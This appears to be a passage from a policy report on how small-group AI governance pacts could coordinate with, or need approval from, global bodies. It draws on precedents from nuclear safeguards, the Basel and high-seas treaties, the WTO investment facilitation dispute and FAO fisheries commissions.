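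A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal duties so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A smaller group can sometimes get a commitment that the larger one can't. Some scholars credit the American-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on climate with securing non-binding promises from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

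Later writers on AI have mostly preferred many bodies with better links between them. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that governments should expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Huw Roberts and colleagues, writing in *International Affairs* the same year, proposed strengthening existing institutions and the coordination among them, because rivalry between states made a powerful new institution unrealistic. Cameron Kerry and colleagues at the Brookings Institution favour networks of governments and experts over a UN superstructure.

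The main disagreement is over whether overlapping bodies will come to coordinate on their own. Trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades, and few people who worry about dangerous AI capabilities think there is that much time. Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether AI bodies contradict each other or cooperate and fill gaps, and centralising further only if coordination fails. A duty to coordinate would oblige groups to start cooperating before anyone knows whether they would have done so anyway. People who distrust a central institution can accept this duty more easily than an approval rule, since each group still makes its own decisions.

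### Consultation on the high seas

A global treaty can also require coordination with smaller bodies, as does the UN agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, adopted in 2023 and in force since January 2026. When negotiations began, other organisations already managed fishing, shipping and seabed mining outside national waters, and their members did not want a new conference to overrule those organisations. (A few of the fisheries bodies had needed the approval of the UN's food and agriculture agency.) Under Article 5, the parties must apply the agreement in a way that does not undermine existing bodies and that promotes coordination with them.

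For example, when governments propose a marine protected area, the secretariat notifies the existing bodies and asks for their views on the proposal and for information about measures they have already taken. The parties then decide, but if a measure lies within another body's powers, they can only recommend that the body adopt it. The global conference therefore consults the smaller groups, which is the reverse of what people usually mean when they ask AI pacts to consult the UN.

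A future AI treaty could include the same promise, and the United States and China might join more readily if they knew it would not displace their own arrangements. But the word "undermine" is ambiguous. It could mean only making an existing body less effective, in which case global rules may overlap with the body's rules if they help it do its job. It could also mean intruding on the body's subject area, in which case the global conference should not make rules there at all. The second reading would be dangerous for AI, because two governments could agree on very mild testing rules and then object that any stricter global standard undermined their pact.

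### A minimum standard for hazardous waste

The Basel Convention of 1989, the main treaty on international trade in hazardous waste, sets a minimum standard for separate agreements. Its parties generally may not trade such waste with countries outside the treaty. Article 11 lets parties trade it under separate agreements, with each other or with non-parties, if those agreements are "no less environmentally sound" than the convention, in the summary by SPREP, the Pacific islands' environmental organisation. Parties must also take the interests of developing countries into account.

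A slightly different test applies to agreements that a country made before it joined Basel. They may continue if they are compatible with the environmentally sound management that the convention requires, according to the text in the legal database Lexaris. In both cases the parties must notify the secretariat, which lists the agreements on the Basel Convention's *Bilateral, Multilateral and Regional Agreements and Arrangements* page. Vienna Convention Article 41 covers side agreements among a treaty's own parties, but Basel's Article 11 also covers agreements with non-parties. This has mattered most for the United States, which has never ratified Basel but trades waste with other wealthy countries under an OECD arrangement.

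The minimum is effective only if someone checks agreements against it, and no Basel body has to do so before trade begins. In 2020 Canada, a Basel party, and the United States made an arrangement on non-hazardous waste so that their trade in plastic scrap could continue after stricter Basel rules took effect in January 2021. Environmental lawyers objected that the arrangement did not guarantee the waste would be managed to the Basel standard. The trade continued without a Basel ruling on their objection.

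An AI treaty could copy the rule and forbid its parties to rent computing power to countries outside it, except under an agreement that is "no less safe". Outsiders with large data centres would then have a reason to accept safety terms, and the rule would reduce leakage. But if an agreement capped training runs more tightly than the treaty and didn't require incident reports, nobody could say whether it was more or less safe overall. The drafters would do better to compare the rules item by item, so that a strong cap could not make up for missing incident reports. Such a minimum would still let groups adopt stricter rules, so it suits AI pacts better than a uniform standard would.

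### Two sets of nuclear inspectors in Europe

The longest record of shared work comes from European nuclear inspection. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, tells its history in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). Under the Euratom Treaty, which six states signed in 1957, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) had to make sure that nobody diverted civil nuclear material to other purposes. The United States, then the largest supplier, insisted that its exports remain traceable and in civilian use. The inspections were also meant to keep West Germany from building a nuclear bomb.

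The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also founded in 1957, had a global mandate for the same kind of work. Its first director, the American Sterling Cole, fought the US decision to let the Europeans inspect themselves because he feared that other regions, including Latin America, would demand the same right.

The two systems had to be linked after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, because the treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection. It lets them make the necessary agreement with the IAEA as a group. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty but said they would ratify it only after reaching a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. Fischer, writing from inside the agency in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, records that talks began in November 1971 and took seven rounds. The parties, which by then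 included Denmark and Ireland, signed in April 1973. The agreement would bring more than half of the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons under the treaty's inspections.

The IAEA published the terms as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973). Under Article 3, Euratom cooperates with the IAEA, which checks Euratom's findings, partly through independent measurements, and must take "due account" of how effective the European system is. Article 4 tells both sides to avoid unnecessary duplication. In practice, Euratom staff collect and check the plant operators' reports and send accounts to the IAEA every month. IAEA inspectors can examine the design documents for especially sensitive plants on European premises, without taking a copy away.

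Fischer described the method as a thin layer of IAEA sampling on top of a fatter Euratom layer. Suppose Euratom inspectors take 200 samples of nuclear fuel and the records for ten of them are false. If IAEA inspectors pick 30 of the 200 at random and measure them again, they have about an 81 percent chance of catching at least one false record. With 60 samples, the chance is about 97 percent. The IAEA can do much less work than Euratom and still be fairly confident in the full set of records, provided it chooses the samples at random and makes its own measurements.

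The early working arrangements wasted much of this advantage. At plants handling low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, and they watched Euratom's inspectors work. At plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two formed joint teams. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that one plant making mixed uranium and plutonium fuel took up 650 days of IAEA inspectors' time a year, far more than necessary. It also reports that in 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples across the European sites and Euratom probably took at least as many, when about half the total would have been enough. Each was also developing its own video surveillance system.

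In April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, agreed on a New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person". Where each organisation used to send someone to do a task, one inspector now does it for both, with quality checks so that each can still reach its own conclusion. The two organisations also began to share laboratories, instruments, training and research. At ordinary power reactors, an inspector from either one could make the quarterly visits, and staff from both reviewed the surveillance recordings together in Luxembourg.

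IAEA inspection at one German uranium fuel plant fell from 450 days a year to 65. Across the countries concerned, it fell from about 3,000 days to 1,200, partly because two large plants closed. The agency moved some of the saved effort to the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union. Blix had told the IAEA's governors that a genuine partnership would be acceptable but handing over the agency's tasks would not, because the IAEA needed access to all necessary information and had to draw its own conclusions.

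#### What the partnership did not settle

The balance shifted again in 2004, when an additional protocol took effect, allowing the IAEA to look for nuclear material that states had not declared. Euratom's inspectors mainly verify declared material, and Mildenstein describes Euratom's part in the new work as little more than passing information between the member states and the agency. The two systems can still complement each other. In one member state, IAEA inspectors found material that the plant operator had written off as used up, discarded or sent to waste. The IAEA took no enforcement measures, but in 2021 the European Commission, which has powers over companies, issued a formal warning.

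Other disagreements are about who decides. The IAEA increasingly inspects sites at 24 to 48 hours' notice. Euratom inspectors must take part in some of these inspections, so Euratom keeps staff on standby. Mildenstein also warns that having the IAEA do a job without Euratom may not comply with the legal agreement.

The largest dispute concerns the IAEA's "state-level concept", under which the agency plans its inspections country by country. *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* (Koutsoyannopoulos, Kahnmeyer and colleagues, 2013) gave the European Commission's view that a regional-level concept should complement it. The dispute matters because the member states gave Euratom legal authority over nuclear inspection, and planning for each state separately partly bypasses that authority. A committee of officials from the IAEA and Euratom handles such questions and meets at a senior level every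 year. The safeguards agreements also provide for arbitration, but no case has ever reached it.

#### Argentina and Brazil

Cole's fear of a Latin American version came true in 1991, when Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspection agency, ABACC. Both had kept parts of their nuclear programmes secret, and under ABACC each country's inspectors examine the other's sites. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA then signed a four-way agreement. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, ABACC and the IAEA draw independent conclusions but coordinate their work and avoid needless duplication.

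ABACC is probably the closer parallel for AI, because its members were rivals who built a small arrangement for themselves and then connected it to the global one. But such an arrangement can also give its members a reason to refuse outside inspection. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil argues that ABACC is a substitute for the additional protocol, which would give the IAEA wider inspection powers. Two AI powers could likewise cite their mutual tests to refuse an independent one.

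### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law comes closest to setting a common minimum, one of these three forms of coordination. Under Article 27, parties that already have an agreement on the same matters may keep applying it if they do so consistently with the convention's object and purpose. The same condition applies to EU rules, and EU members must still apply the convention in full towards the other parties. The article does not require any party to consult the others first.

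The minimum leaves much to each government. For private companies, a party may apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. A company working in all three would have three different sets of duties under the same treaty.

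The convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026 the Dutch register listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from its own member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027.

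### The institutes that test AI models

The network of government AI institutes is the nearest thing to an inspectorate for shared testing. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and the UK's new role as coordinator. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. China, India and all of Latin America are absent, so the network is a small group that might itself have a duty to coordinate with a global body.

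The members have run joint tests since the beginning. In a second exercise, Singapore, Japan and the UK led work on whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, leaving the United States as the only member that did not. The testers gave two models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. The testers also used another AI model to judge the answers, and its ratings did not always match those of human reviewers.

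A third exercise covered AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in scoring the models, so governments learned little from the exercise about whether a particular agent was safe.

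The network, whose new name is abbreviated NAAIMES, met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first common guidance, written for independent evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the guidance advises evaluators to define the purpose of a test before choosing a benchmark, record the settings and scoring rules so that others can compare results, make a serious effort to draw out what the model can do, and keep proper logs.

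The network's members share much less than Euratom and the IAEA do. Inspectors from both nuclear bodies measure grams of uranium and plutonium and can reweigh the same sample, while AI testers are still working out how to measure. The network's members also have no collective right to enter a laboratory, and none has committed to relying on another's results when deciding whether a model is safe to release. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, CAISI, said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

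Having many testers also allows for different tests, an advantage that the nuclear comparison obscures. If every institute used the same test, developers could train their models to pass it and all the institutes would miss the same dangers. A sensible protocol would therefore standardise how testers record and report results, but leave them free to invent new tests.

### What AI pacts could hold in common

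A shared minimum would have to be short, because rival governments could refuse any item in it. A common threshold for reporting incidents seems the most useful place to begin, since existing rules already differ. A 2025 California law gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. If several pacts added their own definitions, a company could lose time in an emergency working out whom to notify.

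Governments could agree on a few events that every pact must cover, perhaps starting with those that analysts discussed for the US–China channel, such as a stolen model or an intrusion by an AI agent. Each pact could add others, but a country in two pacts could send one warning to both about any event on the shared list.

Test protocols also need common terms, because the same model can score differently under different protocols. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt will report 10 percent. Another who allows ten and counts any success will report about 65 percent, if the attempts are independent. If two pacts used these different protocols and both set their threshold at 50 percent, only one would restrict the model. The minimum should therefore specify the number of attempts, the tools available to the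 model, the scoring rule and the exact version of the model.

| Item | What every pact would include | What exists already | Likely cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident threshold | A short list of events and a deadline for the first warning | National and EU reporting rules, which differ | Months to agree, but no delay to any warning |
| Test protocol | Attempts, tools, scoring, model version and logs | The network's guidance of 2026 | Weeks to adopt, longer to revise |
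| Secrecy rule | What testers publish and what they withhold | Nuclear confidentiality rules; work by Canada's institute | Weeks to months |
| Outside check | A random sample of tests that someone outside the pact repeats | The Euratom–IAEA method, but no global AI inspectorate | Probably years |

The drafters could follow the Canadian institute's approach to secrecy. AISI reports that the Canadian institute recommends that evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive test data and details of how they bypassed a model's safeguards. The IAEA's practice of reading sensitive documents on the owner's premises would also work well at AI laboratories.

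Nuclear precedent suggests that coordination can be slow. Euratom and the IAEA began negotiating in 1971, and their agreement entered into force in 1977, although both already had inspectors. The AI institutes took about 20 months to produce their first common guidance, which is non-binding. If governments had to agree on a shared minimum before making any pact, the pact might no longer be useful by the time they made it.

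They could avoid most of this delay by letting a pact start at once and giving its members perhaps a year to bring it up to the minimum. Consultation could also have a fixed limit. A 30-day comment period on the September agreement between the United States and China would have ended in late October, before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. In an emergency, a pact could start first and its members could consult afterwards. Individual alerts should never wait for consultation, because a warning that an AI agent has attacked another country's computers may be useless after a day.

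Deciding who should write the minimum is harder. The network has the technical staff, and the United States already belongs to it, but most countries do not. The UN's Global Dialogue is open to all but has no testers. The network's members could draft the protocol and bring it to the Dialogue for comment, while the UN's Scientific Panel reviews the evidence behind it. China would have little reason to accept a protocol that its laboratories had not helped write, so the drafters would have to involve Chinese testers before settling the text, which would also add months.

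## Approval and veto by the global body

Under an approval rule, the global body decides whether a pact goes ahead. A duty to coordinate may slow the pact down and change its text, but leaves that decision to its members. Depending on the global body's voting rules, approval can be almost automatic or almost impossible to get.

### Four ways to approve a pact

Under a *majority* rule, a pact passes if enough states vote for it, usually more than half or two-thirds. Under *consensus*, it passes if nobody at the meeting formally objects, so a state that stays away cannot stop it. (Unanimity is stricter, because every state has to say yes.)

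A *silence* rule treats a missing answer as consent, whether from one state or from the whole body. The *Agreement for the Establishment of a General Fisheries Commission for the Mediterranean* (1997), from the UN's food and agriculture agency (FAO), has something close to each. If a state wants to join with a reservation, meaning an exemption from part of the agreement, every existing member must accept the reservation, but members that do not reply within three months count as accepting. FAO's governing Council may also disallow changes to the agreement that conflict with FAO's constitution or purposes, but the changes stand if the Council does nothing.

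Silence rules are quick, but they can treat an overworked embassy's failure to respond as consent. Naidu (2026) raises this concern in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* about small trade delegations that fail to follow a matter in time. Naidu coordinates the trade programme at the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, many of which have small delegations.

Some bodies give a veto only to certain members. In the UN Security Council, a substantive decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat it by voting against it.

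A veto's effect also depends on whether the state holding it belongs to the pact. Members of a small group can generally veto their own obligations, since nobody can bind a state that won't sign, and many groups take later decisions by consensus too. A published draft treaty on superintelligence also includes vetoes held by members. If one of five states refuses to join, the other four can usually carry on without it. But an outside state with a veto takes on none of the obligations, and the five cannot avoid its veto by leaving it out of the pact, since it is already outside.

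### The arithmetic of consent

If each state is 95 percent likely to consent to a pact and decides independently of the others, the chance that *n* states all consent is 0.95ⁿ. That is 77 percent for five states, 23 percent for 29 (the number of signatories to the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety), and about one in 20,000 for all 193 UN members. For an even chance that all 193 consent, each would have to be 99.6 percent likely to do so.

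| Rule | Who can stop the pact | Chance of approval on these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of 193 states | A bloc of more than a third | Practically certain |
| Consensus of 193 states | Any state that objects | 0.005 percent |
| Consensus of 193, with silence as consent | Any state that objects in time | 14 percent, if only one state in 100 would object and the other four merely fail to answer |
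| Security Council | Any of five permanent members, or seven of the 15 members together | 77 percent |

The Security Council is about as likely to approve a measure as a five-member pact because only five states have a veto, and the other ten are very unlikely to provide fewer than the four additional votes needed.

Governments don't really decide independently, because they follow allies, regional groups and whichever large country they depend on. If the 193 states voted as ten blocs, each 95 percent likely to consent, the chance of agreement would be 60 percent. If they all moved together, it would be 95 percent, the maximum. Negotiators also revise a text until doubtful states can accept it. The 0.005 percent estimate, which assumes independent decisions, is therefore much too low for an ordinary pact.

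Other departures from the model make agreement less likely. States are not equally willing, and one determined opponent brings the probability of agreement close to zero, however willing the other 192 are. Opponents also tend to stay opposed, so a second attempt a year later is not independent of the first. The model also leaves out strategy, since a state that does not object to a pact may still refuse if it thinks it can get something in return for its consent.

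### Hold-up

When a pact needs an outsider's consent, the outsider can demand something in return, which economists call *hold-up*. Suppose the pact is worth 100 units to its members and does the outsider no harm. The outsider can still demand anything worth up to 100 units. It might ask for money, a trade concession, a vote on some other matter or the end of a sanction, and the demand need not relate to AI.

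Hold-up gets worse as the number of outsiders who must consent grows. If ten outsiders each ask for 15, the total of 150 is more than the pact is worth to the members, so they abandon it, even though all ten would have accepted less. Each outsider also has a reason to wait, because the last to consent can ask for whatever remains of the members' gains.

In the European Community, existing members had to agree before a new one could join. In 1984 Greece's prime minister, Andreas Papandreou, threatened to block Spain and Portugal unless the Community spent more on its poorer Mediterranean regions. The other governments agreed to an aid programme in March 1985, and Spain and Portugal joined in January 1986. Greece used its veto to extract money, but its farmers did face new competition from Spain, so the payment was partly compensation. Outsiders find it hard to tell extraction from compensation,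 and a poor country may have few other chances to be heard.

Majority voting removes most of the bargaining power that a veto gives a single state, because the pact's members can seek another state's vote instead. Another remedy is to require an objecting state to show how the pact itself would harm it, though someone then has to judge the explanation.

### What a wait would cost

AI changes more than a fishery does during an 18-month wait for treaty approval. One common measure of AI capability is the length of task a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months (4.5 doublings). A pact written for systems that can do 16-hour tasks would then take effect when systems could do tasks that take a person about nine working weeks.

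Current measurements suggest that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months, though this is uncertain. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the doubling time had been 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at 4.2 months in May 2026, using the stricter test of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, and the AI company Anthropic gave roughly four months in June. Over 18 months, task length would grow about 70-fold at METR's faster rate and about sevenfold at its slower one.

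METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present set of tasks, and the strongest models had reached that point by the spring. In March it also corrected some recent values downward by as much as a fifth. So researchers are least able to measure the latest part of the curve, which matters most here. A system that can work 23 times as long also does not pose 23 times the danger. The calculation supports the more modest claim that a threshold or test that negotiators chose at the start may no longer suit the systems in use by the end.

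Pact members could soften the effect by letting an expert committee update the technical limits, or by applying the pact provisionally while they wait, which the Vienna Convention allows. But a pact applied provisionally could harm outsiders before they had voted on it.

### A pact that one member blocked

The WTO provides the clearest modern test of an approval rule. Most of its agreements bind every member, but those in Annex 4 of its founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement of 1994, bind only the members that accept them. Trade officials call these agreements *plurilateral*, and the best known covers government purchasing.

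Under Article X:9, the members' Ministerial Conference may add a trade agreement to Annex 4 at the request of its parties, but "exclusively by consensus". The word "exclusively" rules out a vote, which the treaty permits on many other matters if consensus fails, though members avoid voting. Naidu describes the article as doubly locked, because changing it would require acceptance by every member. Three-quarters of the members can adopt an interpretation of the treaty, but they may not use that power to get round the amendment rules, so no member can lose its veto without consenting.

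The Investment Facilitation for Development agreement began in December 2017 with 70 WTO members. Its parties would publish their investment rules, simplify their permit procedures and cooperate. Jose notes in *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement* that the agreement does not open markets, protect investors or let them sue governments. Poorer countries can tie some of their obligations to receiving technical help. Negotiators finished the text in November 2023. Over about the next two years, the parties made a dozen formal requests to add it to Annex 4, and India, Türkiye and South Africa refused.

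#### The supporters and the objectors

China promoted the agreement from the beginning, and South Korea and Chile coordinated the talks. *Trade: India blocks IFDA at MC14* (Kanth, 2026) reproduces a list of parties from an early March WTO document. The list includes the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Nigeria, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States. Supporters expected poor countries to gain most, since investors may stay away from places where they cannot find out the rules. Jose is more cautious about that, because investors care more about market size, natural resources and skilled workers than about simple paperwork.

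India mainly objected that the group had no authority to negotiate on investment. WTO members had dropped the subject from their trade round in 2004, and Indian officials argued that 70 governments could not bring it back by themselves. They also held that investment is not trade. If so, Article X:9 would not apply, since it covers only trade agreements. Supporters answered that members had previously concluded plurilateral deals without a mandate from everyone, and that the WTO already deals with more than trade in goods and services.

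Other objections concerned the future. Jayant Dasgupta, quoted in The New Indian Express' *China's investment facilitation pact at WTO may pose systemic risks, caution experts*, pointed out that the parties to an Annex 4 agreement can amend it without the other members, and might later add a right for investors to sue governments. If the pact succeeded, more small groups could bring their deals to the WTO, leaving less time for farm subsidies and other old disputes that matter to poor countries. Small delegations already struggle to attend every meeting. India also had to consider its rivalry with China, since many parties belong to China's Belt and Road investment programme, which runs through territory in Kashmir that India claims.

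India may also have been holding out for a concession on another issue. Its government buys grain from farmers and gives about 813 million people five kilograms each a month. Critics say this exceeds the WTO's limits on farm support. A 2013 truce protects India from legal action, but India wants a permanent settlement. Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) suggested that India might be seeking one in exchange for softening its position on investment. Nandi's *India backs investment facilitation objectives; says WTO not right forum* reported that, in a statement before the 2026 conference, India's commerce department supported the aims of the investment agreement and called a permanent grain settlement "critical".

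That evidence is circumstantial. India had opposed the initiative for years on the same legal grounds, and a government can want two things at one conference without offering to trade one for the other. But nobody outside the Indian government could be sure whether it was offering a trade, and this uncertainty is a drawback of a veto. The other parties did not know whether to rewrite the agreement, offer a concession on grain or give up.

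#### Yaoundé and afterwards

Opposition to the investment facilitation agreement had shrunk by the time trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 March 2026. South Africa had announced in December that it would stop blocking the agreement, and IDOS's *After Yaoundé* (2026) describes signs before the conference that even India was exploring ways to let it pass. Türkiye then dropped its objection, to a standing ovation, according to the WTO's *Members participating in Investment Facilitation for Development (IFD) Agreement*, a press release from the parties' coordinators. Kanth reported that Mozambique, speaking for the African Group, and Cameroon, the host, pleaded with India not to block a deal that might bring investment to the continent. India refused on 28 March, and its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, wrote that his country had "showed the courage to stand alone".

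The coordinators counted 165 of the 166 members as supporters, while Kanth's figure was around 130. The difference probably consists of governments that would not join but did not object, which amounts to approval under consensus. Only one member objected at the meeting, although some earlier press reports had treated every non-party as an opponent.

The case allows a better estimate of the odds of consent than the 95 percent figure. If each of the 166 members had independently had a one in 166 chance of objecting, the agreement would have passed 37 percent of the time. If the chances had also been independent from one request to the next, at least one of a dozen requests would almost certainly have succeeded. All of them failed because the same governments held the same views each time.

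The parties, by then 129, declared the next day that they would bring the agreement into force anyway and keep seeking a place in Annex 4. *Members Participating in the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement*, from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), described this as the start of implementation, while the coordinators wrote more cautiously of exploring "practical pathways". In July the Council of the EU (2026) drew up a decision to support adding the agreement to Annex 4 at any meeting before the next ministerial conference, provided the text did not change.

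In September, India circulated principles for safeguards that plurilateral agreements should meet before entering the WTO, a few days after a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies had endorsed finding "appropriate pathways" for them. According to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026), experts disagreed over whether India had really changed its position or was trying to look more conciliatory, and members could take a long time to turn the principles into rules. By then 131 members, including 94 developing economies, backed the agreement. It was still outside Annex 4 in mid-October, almost three years after negotiators had finished it. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it would grow more than 400-fold over the same period.

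#### What the refusal stopped

India's objection kept the agreement out of the WTO's rulebook, but it could not stop 129 governments from carrying out a treaty among themselves. Supporters of an agreement on electronic commerce had already taken that route. They asked for a place in Annex 4 in February and December 2025, without success. At Yaoundé, 67 members, which account for about 70 percent of world trade according to eTrade for all, announced that they would apply the agreement under interim arrangements. It enters into force after 45 acceptances.

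The countries behind the interim arrangements still wanted help from the WTO's staff. At the WTO's General Council in July, Pakistan and India challenged the arrangements, the United States and Brazil raised questions, and Singapore and China defended the arrangements, as *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026), a post on Trade β Blog, reports. In October the United States criticised the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for agreeing to act as depositary, the official who receives the acceptances. It argued that she had no authority to do so for a blocked agreement, and the EU disagreed (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*, 2026). Naidu reads the treaty as also requiring the consent of all members for access to the WTO's dispute procedure, which would make that access harder to arrange.

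The veto in Article X:9 covers a pact's use of the global body's name, staff and courts, but not whether the pact can exist. How much a similar UN veto would matter to an AI pact would depend on what its members wanted from the UN. A group that needed UN inspectors or money would have to take refusal seriously, while two governments that wanted only a telephone line between them could ignore it.

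### Approval of regional fisheries pacts

FAO has used an approval rule for decades with far less trouble. Under Article XIV of its constitution, the FAO Conference, where all member states sit, can approve an agreement on food or agriculture by two-thirds of the votes cast and submit it to governments to accept. If the agreement applies to only one region, two-thirds of the smaller Council can approve it instead. The agreement must not impose costs on members that do not join, beyond their ordinary FAO contributions. Governments have used the article to set up fisheries commissions in the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean, and several bodies that fight desert locusts.

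One locust commission consists of Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan. The FAO Council considered the draft agreement in June and November 1963, the Conference approved it in December, and it entered into force a year later after three states had accepted it, according to FAO's *Amendments to the Agreement for the Establishment of a Commission* (2001). India and Pakistan were at war within another year, but both are still parties. India thus accepted without difficulty a small-group pact that needed a global body's approval.

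Approval by the global body can be slow. The locust commission's members adopted some routine amendments in September 2000, and 13 months later FAO's legal committee still had to check them before the Council could vote. For the Mediterranean commission, the longer delay came from its own members. They amended their agreement in October 1997 and the Council approved the changes in November, but the new obligations then had to wait for two-thirds of the members to accept them, which took until 2004.

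Approval has worked better at FAO than at the WTO for several reasons. The most obvious is the voting rule, since India's lone objection would not have blocked approval under two-thirds voting. FAO's lawyers also check only whether a text fits the organisation's constitution and is in proper legal form, which is a narrower question than whether it is wise or sets a bad precedent. Finally, the governments that want an FAO agreement usually draft it in meetings that FAO organises, so officials can raise problems before anyone has signed.

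The stakes are also lower for FAO agreements. Few countries outside the region lose anything when four governments share news of locust swarms. States that dislike FAO's terms can create a fisheries body independently, as they did in the North Atlantic. Those that come to FAO seek its approval because they want its staff, experts or standing, so the Council gets the easy cases. A regional agreement to share AI testers or incident reports might be similarly easy to approve, but an AI pact between great powers would not be.

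The approval procedure worked, but FAO's approval did not make the Mediterranean fisheries pact strict. Members of the pact's commission can recommend catch limits by a two-thirds majority, but any member can escape the obligation by objecting within 120 days. Fleets there still overfish many of the stocks that the commission manages.

Taiwan's exclusion is another drawback of belonging to the UN system. Taiwan has a large tuna fleet in the Indian Ocean, yet it cannot join the tuna commission there because FAO does not recognise it as a state. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If a pact on chips needed a UN body's approval, Taiwan would have no vote on it.

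### The case for approval

The case for requiring approval is strongest when a pact shifts danger from its members to outsiders. Suppose five governments let one another's companies test autonomous hacking agents on the open internet, provided the agents avoid targets in those five countries. The members would be safer, but the risk would fall on everyone else. Notification would let outsiders find out about the pact and a duty to consult would let them object, but an approval rule could let them stop it. A small state without chip exports to withhold or a large market to close might have no other way to influence the outcome.

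An approval rule could also prevent harm without any refusals, because negotiators who know that others must consent may drop a harmful clause before they publish a draft. A record of refusals would therefore understate the rule's effect. But this argument depends on several assumptions that the trade and fisheries cases put in doubt.

For a veto to work, refusal has to stop the pact, and at the WTO it didn't. Governments that wanted to test hacking agents could reach an informal understanding and not submit it for approval. Approval can work where the global body controls something the members need, such as a market, a supply of chips or legal recognition. Without that control, refusal mainly affects governments that care about their reputation for following the rules, and they are the least likely to make such a pact.

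The body also has to block the right pacts. The investment agreement placed no obligations on outsiders, and its parties promised to extend its benefits to them, yet a single government kept it out. GATT working parties never condemned any agreement, which may have been the opposite mistake. Neither record suggests that a committee of governments can reliably identify harmful pacts. WTO members have proposed limits on objections that would suit AI better than a plain veto. Switzerland has suggested an understanding that states should not block decisions that neither affect their interests nor require them to implement anything. Argentina would require an objector to give written reasons, cite a vital national interest and bear the burden of proof. Naidu sorts these proposals by the legal change each would need, and Argentina's would need every member's acceptance, including that of the members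 it is meant to restrain.

If a pact would lower the danger for members and outsiders alike, each month spent waiting for approval also exposes both to that danger. The comparison with trade is weakest here, because when a trade agreement is blocked, some investment is lost but the old rules still apply. If two rival governments can't start warning each other about runaway AI agents, they remain in a dangerous situation.

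The claim about weak states is harder to judge. Formally, consensus gives Vanuatu the same veto as India. In practice, India, with its large market and big delegation, held out alone against more than a hundred governments, while South Africa and Türkiye, neither of them small, gave way. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that the other deadlock at Yaoundé, over tariffs on electronic transmissions, was between the United States and Brazil. Twenty-eight of the world's poorest countries had joined the investment agreement, so India's veto denied them something they had asked for.

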